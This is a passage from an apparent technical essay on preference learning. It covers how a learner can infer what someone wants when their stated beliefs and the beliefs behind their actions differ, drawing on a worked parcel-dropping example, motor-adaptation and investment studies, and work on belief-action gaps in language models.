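The random information also handles reporting errors differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people who see an encouraging fact give forecasts 2 points higher on average than people who don't, and put 10 points more of their money into stocks. The slope is 10/2 = 5, which with a variance of 0.04 implies a risk aversion of 1/(5 × 0.04) = 5, well within the usual range. Careless answers and habitual optimism should be equally common in both groups, so they cancel out when the researchers compare averages. Ameriks and colleagues had to estimate the errors from mismatches between answers, and could have missed any error that all the answers shared.

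Even with random assignment, the estimated slope can be wrong. It comes out too low if people repeat an encouraging fact in their forecast without believing it. It comes out too high if the fact also makes shares seem safer and people buy more of them for that reason.

Differences in people's other beliefs can also weaken the link between a belief and behaviour in ordinary data. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) used survey responses to simulate how people save and invest when their beliefs about returns, work and survival are related. In these simulations, a single expectation affected behaviour much less than when they changed one belief at a time. Someone who expects high returns from shares might also worry about losing their job, and so hold no more shares than anyone else. By contrast, telling people a fact about the stock market is likely to change what they expect from shares without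 changing most of their other beliefs.

The two studies differ in many ways, including the country and the people surveyed, so it is hard to say how much each reason contributes. According to an online summary of *Beliefs and Portfolios*, the results match theory only when the researchers use the differences in belief created by randomly assigned information. If so, removing practical obstacles isn't enough to make choices match theory, and reporting errors or other differences between people must weaken the link between stated beliefs and choices even when the choice is hypothetical.

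A learner could make the one-belief model fit Ameriks and colleagues' data by setting report reliability close to zero. The learner would then almost ignore what investors say they expect, and would mispredict what they choose when they face no obstacles.

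## Modelling two beliefs and what decides which one acts

The worker's answer is a poor guide to where she lets go of a parcel by hand but a good guide to the release point she writes down for a machine, so a single report reliability can't describe both. The two-belief model explains the difference by giving her an *acting belief*, which guides practised movements such as releasing a parcel, and a separate *stated belief*, which guides what she says and plans on paper. The same description would fit the pendulum study, where most of the students who caught the ball well drew its path wrongly.

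The context affects which belief makes a choice. Let w be the probability that the acting belief made it. Then

P(a | s) = w × P(a | s, acting belief) + (1 − w) × P(a | s, stated belief)

Each probability on the right comes from the usual rule, with one of the two beliefs as b in the formula for Q. The reward function is the same in both, so she wants the same things whichever belief she acts on. The decision belief is the one that led to her choice. When w is 1, the learner relies on her actions alone, and when w is 0, it takes her statement at face value.

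The calculation needs only two sets of predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether both should count as beliefs.

### A lever and a keypad

Suppose the worker can release the parcel either by pulling a hand lever while riding the carriage or by typing a release point into a keypad before she sets off. The parcel drops from directly above the nearer of two bins.

The learner no longer multiplies the evidence from her drops and her statement together, because they are evidence about different beliefs. Her five one-bin drops give a 0.999 chance that her acting belief is carry-forward, and her statement gives a 0.2 chance that her stated belief is. The probability that carry-forward produced the choice is therefore

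q = 0.999w + 0.2(1 − w)

Pulling the lever is much like her usual drops, so the learner sets w to 0.95. Typing a number gives her time to reason, so it sets w to 0.2. It keeps w above 0 because she may remember where parcels tend to land.

| Control | w | q | P(far bin) = 0.1 + 0.8q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand lever | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Keypad | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The same release point is good evidence that she wants the far bin if she pulled the lever, and weak evidence that she wants the near bin if she typed it. The one-belief model gives 0.90 in both cases.

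P(far bin) crosses 0.5 at w = 0.375. With the lever, the learner could guess w badly wrong and still pick the far bin, but with the keypad, a modest error would reverse its conclusion. Even if w were 0 for the keypad, P(far bin) would only fall to 0.26, the figure from her statement alone.

### Switching and blending

The formula for w assumes that people *switch*, acting on one belief or the other in each choice. They might instead *blend* the two into a single expectation somewhere in between.

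Suppose w is 0.8, only one bin is out, and the worker makes no slips. If she switches, she releases the parcel 2 m before the bin 80% of the time and directly over it otherwise. If she blends, she expects a carry of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 m and releases every parcel 1.6 m before the bin. Her average release point is the same in both cases, so a learner that records only averages can't distinguish the two. But the parcel lands in the bin 80% of the time if she switches, and always lands 0.4 m past it if she blends.

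Switching and blending also lead to different conclusions about what she wants. In the example where she releases over the near bin, suppose the learner is sure of both beliefs. If she switches, q is 0.8 and P(far bin) is 0.74. If she blends, she would aim to release 0.4 m past the near bin to hit the far bin, and 1.6 m before the near bin to hit the near bin. If her releases typically vary by 0.4 m, a release over the near bin is then about 1,800 times as likely if she wants the far bin as if she wants the near one. A learner with the right w can therefore still be much too confident, or not confident enough, if it combines the beliefs in the wrong way.

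### Remembered house prices

*Implicit Extrapolation and the Beliefs Channel of Investment Demand* (Liu and Palmer, 2023) suggests that people put more weight on some evidence when they invest than when they forecast. It used a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents estimated how much house prices in their area had risen over the past 12 months and forecast the change over the next 12. They also divided $1,000 between a savings account paying 2% and a fund that followed local house prices. For most respondents the investment was hypothetical, but the results held among the few who had a chance of being paid.

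If a forecast contains everything a person expects, their memory of past prices should affect their investment only through the forecast. Liu and Palmer tested this on 2,963 responses, controlling for risk tolerance, income, education and other differences between people. Each extra percentage point in a person's forecast went with 0.93 points more of their money in the fund. Among people with the same forecast, each extra point of remembered growth went with 0.54 points more of their money in the fund. This second figure stayed at around 0.5 when they also controlled for how likely people thought various rises and falls were.

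Liu and Palmer also asked some respondents which they relied on more when investing, their own forecast or past growth. The question reminded them of both figures, and 44% chose past growth. These respondents' investments did follow remembered growth more closely. One explained, "I don't know the future, but the past shows that it has grown."

A one-belief model might still explain the 0.54. If people act on one expectation but report it carelessly, their memory of past prices can contain information about the real expectation that the reported forecast lacks. Memory would then help predict investment even if people never used it directly. Liu and Palmer confirmed with a simulation that this can happen, so they looked for evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

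They used people's forecasts of rent and inflation, which also correlated with higher house-price forecasts. If all these factors affect investment only through a single expectation, they should predict investment in the same proportions as they predict the forecast, however noisy the forecast is. Instead, remembered growth predicted investment strongly, while expected rent and inflation hardly predicted it. This is better evidence against simple noise than the 44%, since people don't always know why they chose something. It assumes that expecting higher rent or inflation doesn't discourage people from investing in the fund for some other reason, such as making them more cautious. The researchers found the same pattern among homeowners, who have less reason than renters to worry about rent.

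The slides for an earlier version, Liu and Palmer's *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?* (2020), give an example of how this might work. An investor forecasts 11% price growth but then doubts her forecast, remembers that prices rose 5% last year, and invests as if she expected 7%. The 7% is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on last year's growth and one third on her forecast.

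If a learner applied the Merton rule to her stated forecast of 11%, it would estimate her risk aversion at 1.8 times its true value. That forecast is 9 points above the safe return of 2%, while the expectation she acted on is only 5 points above it.

In their *Internet Appendix*, Liu and Palmer model a person who forms both expectations from the same evidence, which is past growth and a separate signal based on things like rent and the economy. She treats the signal as less reliable when money is at stake. Leaving out her prior expectations, suppose past growth was 4% and the signal points to 10%. If she trusts them equally when forecasting, she says 7%. If she thinks the signal's typical error is twice as large when investing, she gives it a quarter of the weight of past growth, so she acts on 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2%. If she became equally doubtful about both, their relative weights would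 stay the same. The model must therefore assume that she loses more confidence in the signal than in her memory of past growth.

The survey can't show whether individuals blend their forecast with their memory. Each person made one investment choice per survey, and the same average slopes could come from a population in which some people use only their forecast and others only their memory. A learner would need several choices from each person to tell these two possibilities apart.

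### Corrections people don't know they are making

Research on movement gives more direct evidence that two processes can work at once in one person. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), 18 people turned their wrist to move a cursor to targets spaced 45° apart in a ring on a screen. The researchers then rotated the cursor's movement 45° anticlockwise, so that someone who aimed straight at a target would miss it by 45°.

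After one group had missed twice, the researchers told them exactly what was wrong and how to get round it by aiming at the next target clockwise. Their errors immediately dropped to almost nothing. But as they kept using the strategy, the cursor began to drift away from the proper target towards the one they were aiming at.

They were adapting to the rotation without knowing it. When the researchers told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the proper target, they missed by an average of 19° instead of 45°. They also kept making errors in the opposite direction after the researchers switched the rotation off. In a control test with no rotation, people who aimed at the neighbouring target could go back to normal at once, so the strategy itself didn't cause these errors.

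Mazzoni and Krakauer suggest that the motor system predicts the cursor will go where the person aims. When the cursor went to the proper target instead, the mismatch triggered a correction, even though the person had wanted that result. In early trials, the group using an aiming strategy adapted about as fast as a group with no strategy, but it adapted less overall.

Here the stated belief was the accurate one, since people knew exactly what the rotation did. The acting belief was wrong at first and improved with practice, but this made their performance worse because they were already adjusting their aim for the rotation. The worker's practised movement follows the more accurate belief, but a learner shouldn't assume that this is always the case.

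Everyone in the group said they were frustrated at missing the proper target, but someone who saw only the cursor might conclude that they were losing interest in it and starting to prefer its neighbour.

In this experiment, the person's aim already cancelled the whole 45°, and the unconscious correction added to it, so the hand turned too far. Neither switching nor blending describes these movements well. A blend, for example, would lie between what the two beliefs recommend.

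### Separating the aim from the correction

Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, measured the two contributions throughout practice. They had 60 people reach for targets with the same 45° rotation, without telling them about it. Half of them saw a ring of numbered landmarks and said before each reach which number they were aiming at. If someone's hand turned 45° and they said they were aiming 15° to the side, the other 30° was a correction they hadn't planned.

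The reported aims varied widely at first and then settled down, while the unplanned correction grew slowly. By the end of 320 reaches, the unplanned correction averaged 26.2° for people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach and 33.9° for people who saw it throughout. Most of the remaining correction came from their aim.

The subtraction assumes that the aim and the correction add together. Taylor and colleagues could check this because they later hid the cursor and told everyone to aim straight at the target. Any remaining turn of the hand should have matched the unplanned correction. It was about 5° smaller on average, and the two measures correlated at only 0.36 across individuals. The researchers think that much of the adaptation faded during a short break and the first few reaches without feedback, which would explain the difference in averages. But 't Hart, Taqvi and colleagues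 (2024) tested the assumption in several ways in *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add* and found that it doesn't hold. They recommend measuring both the aim and the correction directly.

A preference learner likewise can't find the worker's acting belief by subtracting what she says from what she does. It needs some choices that depend mainly on one belief, such as quick drops with a known goal, and others that depend mainly on the other.

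Asking about aims may also have changed what people did. People who reported their aim corrected for the rotation faster in the first few reaches than those who didn't, though seeing the landmarks could also have helped.

### Accurate forces and a lasting illusion

When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. A common explanation was that people expect the smaller object to be lighter, use too little force, and are surprised by how hard it is to lift. In 2000, Flanagan and Beltzner tested this by having people lift a small and a large box in turn, by handles that measured their finger force. Bennett, in *Hands, not eyes, hold clue to illusion*, reports that 40 people took part and that both boxes weighed 0.39 kg. The small box was a 5.2 cm cube and the large one a 10.9 cm cube, with about nine times the volume.

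In Flanagan Lab's *distinct sensorimotor and perceptual weight memories*, people used too much force on a large box and too little on a small one in the first few lifts. They then learned to match their force to the true weights, but still felt that the small box was heavier. The lab concludes that the system controlling movement can work independently of the one behind conscious perception.

This matters to a preference learner because the two systems may guide different choices. Suppose one of these people has to carry a box upstairs and picks the large one. A learner that inferred her beliefs from her lifting forces would conclude that she knew the boxes weighed the same, and might infer that she likes large boxes. If it used her reports instead, it would infer that she probably wanted the lighter load.

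The experiment is weaker evidence that a person holds two beliefs about what will happen. People reported how heavy a box felt, and someone can feel that one box is heavier while knowing that it isn't, just as one line can look longer than another even after a person has measured both and found them equal.

The separation may not be complete, either. In *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception*, Harris, Saccone and colleagues (2024) note that several studies have replicated Flanagan and Beltzner's result, but in others the forces adapted only partly or not at all. They also describe an experiment by van Polanen and Davare in which people lifted identical-looking light and heavy cubes. The light cube felt lighter just after the heavy one, because people used more force to lift it. If the expectations behind people's movements can affect what they report, the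 two readouts aren't fully independent.

### What shifts the weight

The learner needs to know what makes w rise or fall. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, people who could watch the cursor throughout relied more on the unplanned correction, so the feedback available during a task seems to affect w. Preparation time also matters, since Leow, Gunn and colleagues (2017) found in *Estimating the implicit component of visuomotor rotation learning* that giving people less time before each movement could suppress deliberate re-aiming, at least when the targets were widely spread.

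Confidence had a similar effect on investors. In the simplest version of Liu and Palmer's analysis, each point of remembered growth added 0.53 points to the housing investment of people who were equally confident in their memory and their forecast. For people who were one step more confident in their forecast than in their memory, on a five-step scale, remembered growth had almost no effect.

A learner shouldn't raise w towards 1 just because someone has done a task many times, even though skilled movements often feel automatic. In Wilterson and Taylor's *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021), the unconscious part of the adaptation still levelled off over five days of training. People can also change their strategy when an automatic correction makes them miss. Taylor and colleagues report that when people continue Mazzoni and Krakauer's task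 for longer, the drift reverses after about 100 trials and the cursor eventually hits the target again.

These results support a high w when the worker pulls the lever quickly while watching the bins go by, and a low w when she types a number before setting off. They don't establish the specific values 0.95 and 0.2.

### Why one context is not enough

Suppose the worker makes many lever drops with one bin out, and releases the parcel 2 m early 80% of the time. Assume for simplicity that her acting belief is certainly carry-forward and her stated belief is certainly straight-down. If e is her chance of a slip, the share of early releases is

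e + (1 − 2e)w

A slip rate of 10% with a w of 0.875 gives 80%, and so does a slip rate of 20% with a w of 1. So the learner can't tell whether she sometimes acts on her stated belief or slips more often than it assumed.

Now suppose she also uses the keypad for single bins and enters a point 2 m early 26% of the time. With 10% slips, w is 0.2 for the keypad, and with 20% slips it is 0.1. Both slip rates still fit perfectly, and under both, the acting belief mostly determines how she uses the lever and the stated belief mostly determines what she enters on the keypad. The learner can therefore infer that w differs between the two controls, even if it can't determine the exact values.

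The learner doesn't need the exact value of w for contexts it has already observed. If the bins start out equally likely, P(far bin) after a release over the near one is the share of early releases she makes with that control when her goal is known. This is 0.80 for the lever and 0.26 for the keypad, whichever slip rate is right. The learner does need w to interpret a choice in a new context, such as her first use of a joystick. It then has to judge whether a joystick is more like a lever or a keypad.

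The two-bin release can't reveal the weight w, because when both bins are equally likely, she has a 50% chance of releasing over the near one whatever w is.

People can also perform equally well while relying on different mixes of learning processes. The conference abstract *Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation* describes two groups who practised in different ways and learned to correct for a distorted cursor equally quickly and fully. One group relied more on deliberate strategy and the other more on unconscious adaptation, so each did better on a different kind of new target.

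The freedom to choose w is also the model's main weakness. A learner that can pick a new weight after each choice can explain almost any choice. It can attribute the same choice to thinking in words if it already estimates that the worker wants the near bin, or to instinct if it estimates that she wants the far one. To avoid this, the learner should set w from what it can observe before the choice, such as the type of control and the time available, and use the same rule every time.

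### One reward function for both beliefs

The model assumes that the worker wants the same thing whichever belief guides her action, so the learner can combine evidence from different contexts. Suppose she pulls the lever over the near bin for one parcel and types the same release point for the next, and the learner assumes that both parcels are for the same bin. The lever pull is evidence for the far bin, and the keypad entry is weaker evidence for the near one. Together they give P(far bin) of about 0.80.

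Using one reward function for both beliefs would be a mistake if she actually wanted the parcels in different bins when she types and when she pulls the lever. For example, she might type the bin on today's order sheet but pull the lever for the bin she has been filling all morning. A learner could allow for this by giving each belief its own reward function, but it would then have much more freedom to fit her choices, and it could no longer use her lever pulls to learn what she wants when she types.

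Research on movement gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Taylor and colleagues argue that people change their aim because they missed the target, while the unconscious correction responds to the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* similarly describes the two processes as solving different problems, and only the deliberate one as serving to reach the goal. But *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* concludes that errors in the task drive both.

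If Taylor and colleagues are right, the drift in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment didn't serve any goal the person had. A preference learner could still use one reward function, but it would have to model the unconscious correction as a change in how an aim becomes a movement. A learner that treated every part of the movement as serving a goal would wrongly infer that the person preferred the neighbouring target.

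## Finding out which model fits, and what a wrong one costs

A learner can make any of the four models fit the worker's five drops and her answer if it allows for enough slips and noise, so it needs data for which the models make different predictions. It should first set aside some of her choices to test its predictions on later. Then it can repeat each readout, vary the control and the time she has, and give her new information late in the process, because she can't unlearn it.

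The table gives the predictions for choices with only one bin out. An early release is one about 2 m before the bin.

| Test | Her drops reveal the belief | Her statement is the belief | One belief, noisy statement | Two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the drops and the question | Drops agree with each other | Drops scatter around what she says | Her average answer moves towards her drops, unless her answers share a bias | Drops and answers each settle, but on different distances |
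| Change the control or the time | Early releases with every control | Releases over the bin with every control | The same expected distance with every control | Early releases with the lever, releases over the bin with the keypad |
| Give her new information | All her choices shift together, whatever she says | Her choices shift when her statement does | Statements and choices shift in the same direction | Statements and typed choices can shift while lever releases stay put |
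| Predict choices the learner set aside | Past drops predict best | Statements predict best | A fixed mix of the two predicts best | The best predictor depends on the control |

### How noisy each readout is

The pendulum study shows why repetition matters, since noise might explain why students' catches and drawings correlated at only 0.17. Suppose that one belief lay behind both, and that independent noise was the only thing separating them. Then

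correlation² = reliability of catches × reliability of drawings

Here reliability means the share of the variation in a reading that would appear again if the student repeated it, which is different from the worker's report reliability. If the catches have a reliability of about 0.52, the figure from students' repeated catches, the drawings have a reliability of

0.17² / 0.52 = 0.06

So if noise were the whole explanation, the drawings would have to be about 94% noise.

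Smith and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is rough. The 0.17 is an average of correlations that ran from about −0.4 to 0.7 for most students, and each student's 12 bucket positions came from only four drawings. The 0.52 comes from comparing the average of four catches with a fifth, so it isn't strictly a reliability. Converting it into a reliability for the average of all five catches gives about 0.75, which lowers the figure for the drawings to 0.04.

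Other results suggest that the drawings were less noisy than this. A reading with a reliability of 0.06 can't correlate with anything at more than √0.06 = 0.24, except by chance. But the errors in each student's drawings had an average correlation of 0.29 with other students' errors. Among students in the second experiment who drew from a still picture, the average was 0.50, which requires a reliability of at least 0.25. With that reliability, noise alone should have left a correlation of about √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43 between drawings and catches. This is only a hint that something besides noise was involved, because the second experiment used different students, who drew with a mouse, and the correlations again varied widely between students. The comparison also assumes that correlations between errors are comparable with the 0.17.

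Repeated drawings would be a much better test. If students drew each path ten times, with other pictures in between so that they couldn't copy their earlier drawings, averaging would remove most of the noise. If noise alone explains the mismatch between drawings and catches, their correlation should then rise from 0.17 to about 0.45. If a different belief produced the drawings, they would be consistent with one another and the correlation would stay low.

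It would also stay low if people had a single belief but distorted it in the same way whenever they drew. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility, since reading several points off one imagined path could give those points a shared error. Repeating the task can't rule this out, so the learner has to change something about the task.

### Changing the control and the time

The worker pulls the lever quickly but can think about a keypad entry all evening. If she chooses differently with the two controls, the cause could be the control or the time she had to think. The learner can separate these causes by also asking for keypad entries within two seconds and for lever pulls that she plans well in advance.

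Hurrying her will probably cause more slips, which could look like a change of belief. But slips can only pull her choices towards an even split. Suppose she releases early 80% of the time with the lever. If she has a single carry-forward belief, more slips could lower this to 50% on the keypad but no further, so a figure of 26% would need another explanation.

A second belief is one possible explanation, but she may also have misunderstood the keypad. If she thinks the number she types is where the parcel should land, she will type the bin's position even if she expects the parcel to keep moving forward as it falls. The learner can check by having her enter some drops from a stationary carriage and asking her what the number means.

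Extra time may matter less than the type of task. In the pendulum study, catching and releasing each took a few seconds, which gave students some time to think. Smith and colleagues still found no sign that students used the ideas behind their drawings. They suspect that people are more likely to simulate a motion when they have to give a precise answer. A keypad that accepts only exact distances might therefore lead the worker to imagine the fall and bring her typed choices closer to her lever releases.

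### Giving new information

To test whether the worker's lever releases respond to information, the learner should tell her something that neither her statements nor her releases reflect yet, for example that tomorrow's parcels are foam and will carry only 1.5 m. It should hide where the parcels land, or she will start to learn from watching them. A slow-motion film of her own drops wouldn't work for this test, because her releases already match what the film shows.

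Suppose her floor marks move from 0 to 1.5 m and her keypad entries follow, while her lever releases stay at 2 m. The information has then changed the belief she reasons with but not the one behind her practised movements. Similarly, in Mazzoni and Krakauer's cursor task, an explanation changed people's aim at once but didn't stop the unconscious correction. By contrast, in Beutel and Weber's study, facts about the stock market changed both forecasts and hypothetical portfolios, as we would expect if a single belief guided both.

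If her lever releases drop to 1.5 m as well, her marks have gone up while her releases have gone down, and a single belief about the distance can't rise and fall at once. Psychologists use this idea in *state-trace analysis*, which plots one reading against another across many conditions. If one quantity drives both readings in the same direction, the points lie on a curve that never falls.

In *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) defend the method against the objection that it can't distinguish one underlying quantity from several. They argue that it is better than the common practice of checking whether a change affects one task more than another. That practice can mislead because a single belief may affect floor marks a lot and releases only a little.

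Even a curve that turns back shows only that more than one thing is changing. Telling the worker about the foam might change their belief and also correct a habit of marking the floor carelessly. It would be more likely that the worker holds a second belief if the same pattern appeared with several kinds of information and several ways of answering.

### Predicting choices the learner set aside

Suppose the learner set aside ten lever drops and ten keypad entries, all with one bin out, and she released early in eight of the drops and three of the entries. A learner that relies on her drops assigns an early release a probability of 0.90 with either control, and one that relies on her statement assigns it 0.10. The two-belief model, with the same weights as before, assigns it 0.87 for the lever and 0.39 for the keypad.

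Each model can be scored by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to what she actually did, which drops sharply when a model is confident and wrong. The two-belief model scores 0.56, the model based on her drops alone scores 0.33, and the model based on her statement alone scores 0.27. Tossing a coin would score 0.50, so both of the simpler models are worse than guessing. With all five earlier drops included, the noisy-statement model makes almost the same predictions as the drops-only model and does no better.

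Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a much larger test of this kind on language models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, and asked for 16 different responses to every case. Some responses were probabilities, and others were decisions or bets. They assumed that all of a model's responses to a case reflected a single number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from one kind of response and used it to predict the other kind.

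For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable. Adding a second hidden number for each case gave no detectable improvement, so there was no sign that describing these models required two beliefs. A learner could apply the same test to the worker. The second number should help if she acts on different beliefs when she uses the lever and the keypad.

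Liu and Palmer used a related check in their housing study, testing whether remembered prices predict investment among people with the same forecast. Such checks are harder to interpret when nobody knows what the person wants. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two tests that don't require knowing that. A doctor fails the first if, among patients given the same 30% chance of having a disease, the ones the doctor treats turn out to have it more often. The doctor's choices must then reflect something that the stated 30% leaves out. The doctor passes the second if those choices shift consistently towards actions that suit the disease as the stated probability rises. Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that a reasonably rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and make the observed choices only if the agent passes both tests.

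In tests of four language-model set-ups on four medical tasks, the model's action contained some information about the patient that its stated probability lacked in all 16 combinations. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5 or 6% for three of the set-ups and by 15% for the weakest, Llama 4 Scout. A preference learner that finds such an omission has a reason not to take statements at face value, but it still can't tell whether the agent has a second belief or reports a single one carelessly, since careless reports also leave information out.

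Researchers can more easily find the source of a bad choice when they know the true effect of every action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. This let them separate mistakes about the state of the grid from undesirable preferences and from failures to choose the best move given the estimated belief. The value lost through this last kind of failure, which they call the belief-action gap, fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned in writing, even though the researchers could decode its position less precisely. In three cases the model walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.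 A learner that assumed the model always acts on what it knows would have to conclude that the model wanted to hit the wall. However, the separate question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it moved. The inferred preferences also predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new positions after reasoning.

### Which mistakes reverse the answer

If the learner skips these tests, it may use the wrong model. The table shows what happens when the worker releases a parcel over the near bin with two bins out. Each pair of numbers gives the probability that she wants the far bin, first for the lever and then for the keypad.

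| What is true of her | Correct answer | Learner uses her drops, or treats her statement as noisy (0.90, 0.90) | Learner takes her statement at face value (0.10, 0.10) | Learner models two beliefs (0.87, 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, which her drops show | 0.90, 0.90 | Correct | Both reversed | Lever slightly blurred, keypad reversed |
| She acts on what she says | 0.10, 0.10 | Both reversed | Correct | Lever reversed, keypad blurred |
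| Two beliefs | 0.87, 0.39 | Lever almost right, keypad reversed | Lever reversed, keypad too confident | Correct |

The most dangerous mistake is taking her statement at face value with the lever and relying on her drops with the keypad. The two-belief model can also reverse the answer if she has only one belief, so a learner shouldn't adopt it just because it is more flexible.

Some reversals do more harm than others. Suppose she has two beliefs, and the learner sends the next parcel to whichever bin it thinks she wants. Reversing the lever choice cuts its chance of being right from 87% to 13%, but reversing the keypad choice cuts it only from 61% to 39%. A blurred answer leads to the same bin as the correct answer, but it can still do harm if the learner uses its confidence to decide whether to ask her first.

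More data can make a reversal worse. Suppose the worker wants the near bin for ten parcels in a row and acts on the carry-forward belief in only a fifth of her typed choices. She types the point over the near bin seven times and a point 2 m earlier three times. A learner that assumes she always expects parcels to carry forward will calculate odds of 9⁴ (6,561) to 1 that she wants the far bin. The correct model gives odds of about 66 to 1 for the near bin.

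*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds a similar split when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Some errors do little harm, but in the worst case the person's choice is the worst for their true goals among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers nearly the opposite of what they want. The paper suggests that designers could deliberately err towards the safer mistakes.

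A learner's wrong model of a person's mistakes can do more harm than the mistakes themselves. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming a person was roughly rational hurt reward inference much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they haven't considered a more distant one. A learner that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

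For smaller errors there is a more reassuring result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that even a tiny difference between a person's behaviour and the learner's model can badly distort the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the learner has observed. Under a smoothness condition that excludes such people, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the gap between real and assumed behaviour. If the gap comes from a false dynamics belief, it is at most

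2 × number of actions × largest reward × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities in the person's belief and those in the assumed one. If the worker gives a parcel a 95% chance of reaching the far bin and the learner assumes 100%, Δ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Carry-forward and straight-down put all their probability on different places, so between them Δ is 2, the highest possible value. The guarantee is then too loose to prevent a reversal.

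Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on a policy that imitated 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the learner's model came closer to this behaviour, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. The theory assumes that the right model of the person would identify a single reward function, so it doesn't cover cases where several rewards fit equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers both this ambiguity and errors in the model of the person. It gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner draws faulty conclusions.

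### Covering both beliefs

A learner may be able to learn what someone wants without settling which model is right. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider people who rate an AI system's behaviour but may misjudge what it did. In their theory, a rating is the sum of the features the person thinks are present, such as simplicity or safety, each weighted by how much the person likes it. If the learner knows exactly what the person believes and sees enough varied ratings, it can work out the true value of every behaviour to that person.

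The learner doesn't need an exact model of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré say that a broader model *covers* the true one if, whatever the person likes, it can reproduce both their ratings and the true values. It is *complete* if the ratings leave only one possible set of true values. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one always gives the right values, even if the learner never discovers what the person believed.

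In the parcel example, suppose the worker rates proposed release points before seeing any parcel fall, giving 1 if she expects the parcel to land in the bin she wants and 0 otherwise. The learner's model allows for both beliefs.

| Proposed release | She wants the far bin and expects parcels to carry forward | She wants the near bin and expects parcels to fall straight down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m before the near bin | 0 | 0 |
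| Over the near bin | 1 | 1 |
| Over the far bin | 0 | 0 |
| Over the near bin, with the carriage stopped | 0 | 1 |

While the carriage is moving, the two explanations predict identical ratings. When it stops, both beliefs predict that the parcel will land in the near bin, so her rating shows whether she wants it there. The learner can then tell which bin she wants without having to choose between her words and her actions.

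However, a covering model may need more data than the true one. A learner that started with a model in which she expected parcels to carry forward wouldn't have needed to stop the carriage. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

In one of their examples, someone rating computer code overlooks a security flaw. Their ratings are then equally consistent with liking or disliking such flaws, so a learner might start rewarding code for being insecure. Adding a piece of code with a flaw the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still misjudge the other piece.

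This gives a preference learner good reason to keep both readouts as possible beliefs and look for choices where they predict the same outcome. Averaging them into an expected carry of 1 m would be worse, because the averaged model might cover neither belief. But the result is purely theoretical and assumes that the learner knows the person's ratings exactly. Keeping two beliefs also doesn't help if the truth is something else, such as a delay in the worker's hand. The learner could add that possibility, but if it tried to allow for every way of turning wants into behaviour, it would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and no set of ratings would be complete.

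## Which belief to respect when acting for someone

Once a learner has worked out which bin the worker wanted, it may have to release the next parcel for her. It then needs a belief about where parcels land, and this may not be the belief that explained her choice. A learner uses beliefs to interpret a past choice, predict the next one and act for the person.

Suppose she wanted the near bin and typed a release point directly over it, expecting the parcel to fall straight down. The learner should use that belief to interpret her entry, and to predict that she would type the same one if she targeted that bin again tomorrow. But if the learner sets the release point for her, it should disregard the belief and choose a point 2 m before the bin.

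The learner may also need different beliefs to interpret one choice and predict another. If she typed today's release point but will pull the lever tomorrow, the learner should interpret today's choice with her stated belief and predict tomorrow's with her acting belief. Helping her depends on both what she wants and how parcels really fall, so a helper can respect her values without copying her choices, as Kőszegi and Rabin argue.

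### What people believe when words and actions conflict

A helper that lets go of a parcel 2 m early goes against something the worker said. That seems less presumptuous if she really believes that parcels carry forward. Philosophers disagree about what people in her position believe, and their examples are often more serious than her case.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when another student does. The bias also affects her marking. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

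Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads an email saying the bridge he takes to work will close for a month, and realises he'll need a different route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway. He remembers the email when he sees the bridge, but makes the same mistake the day after.

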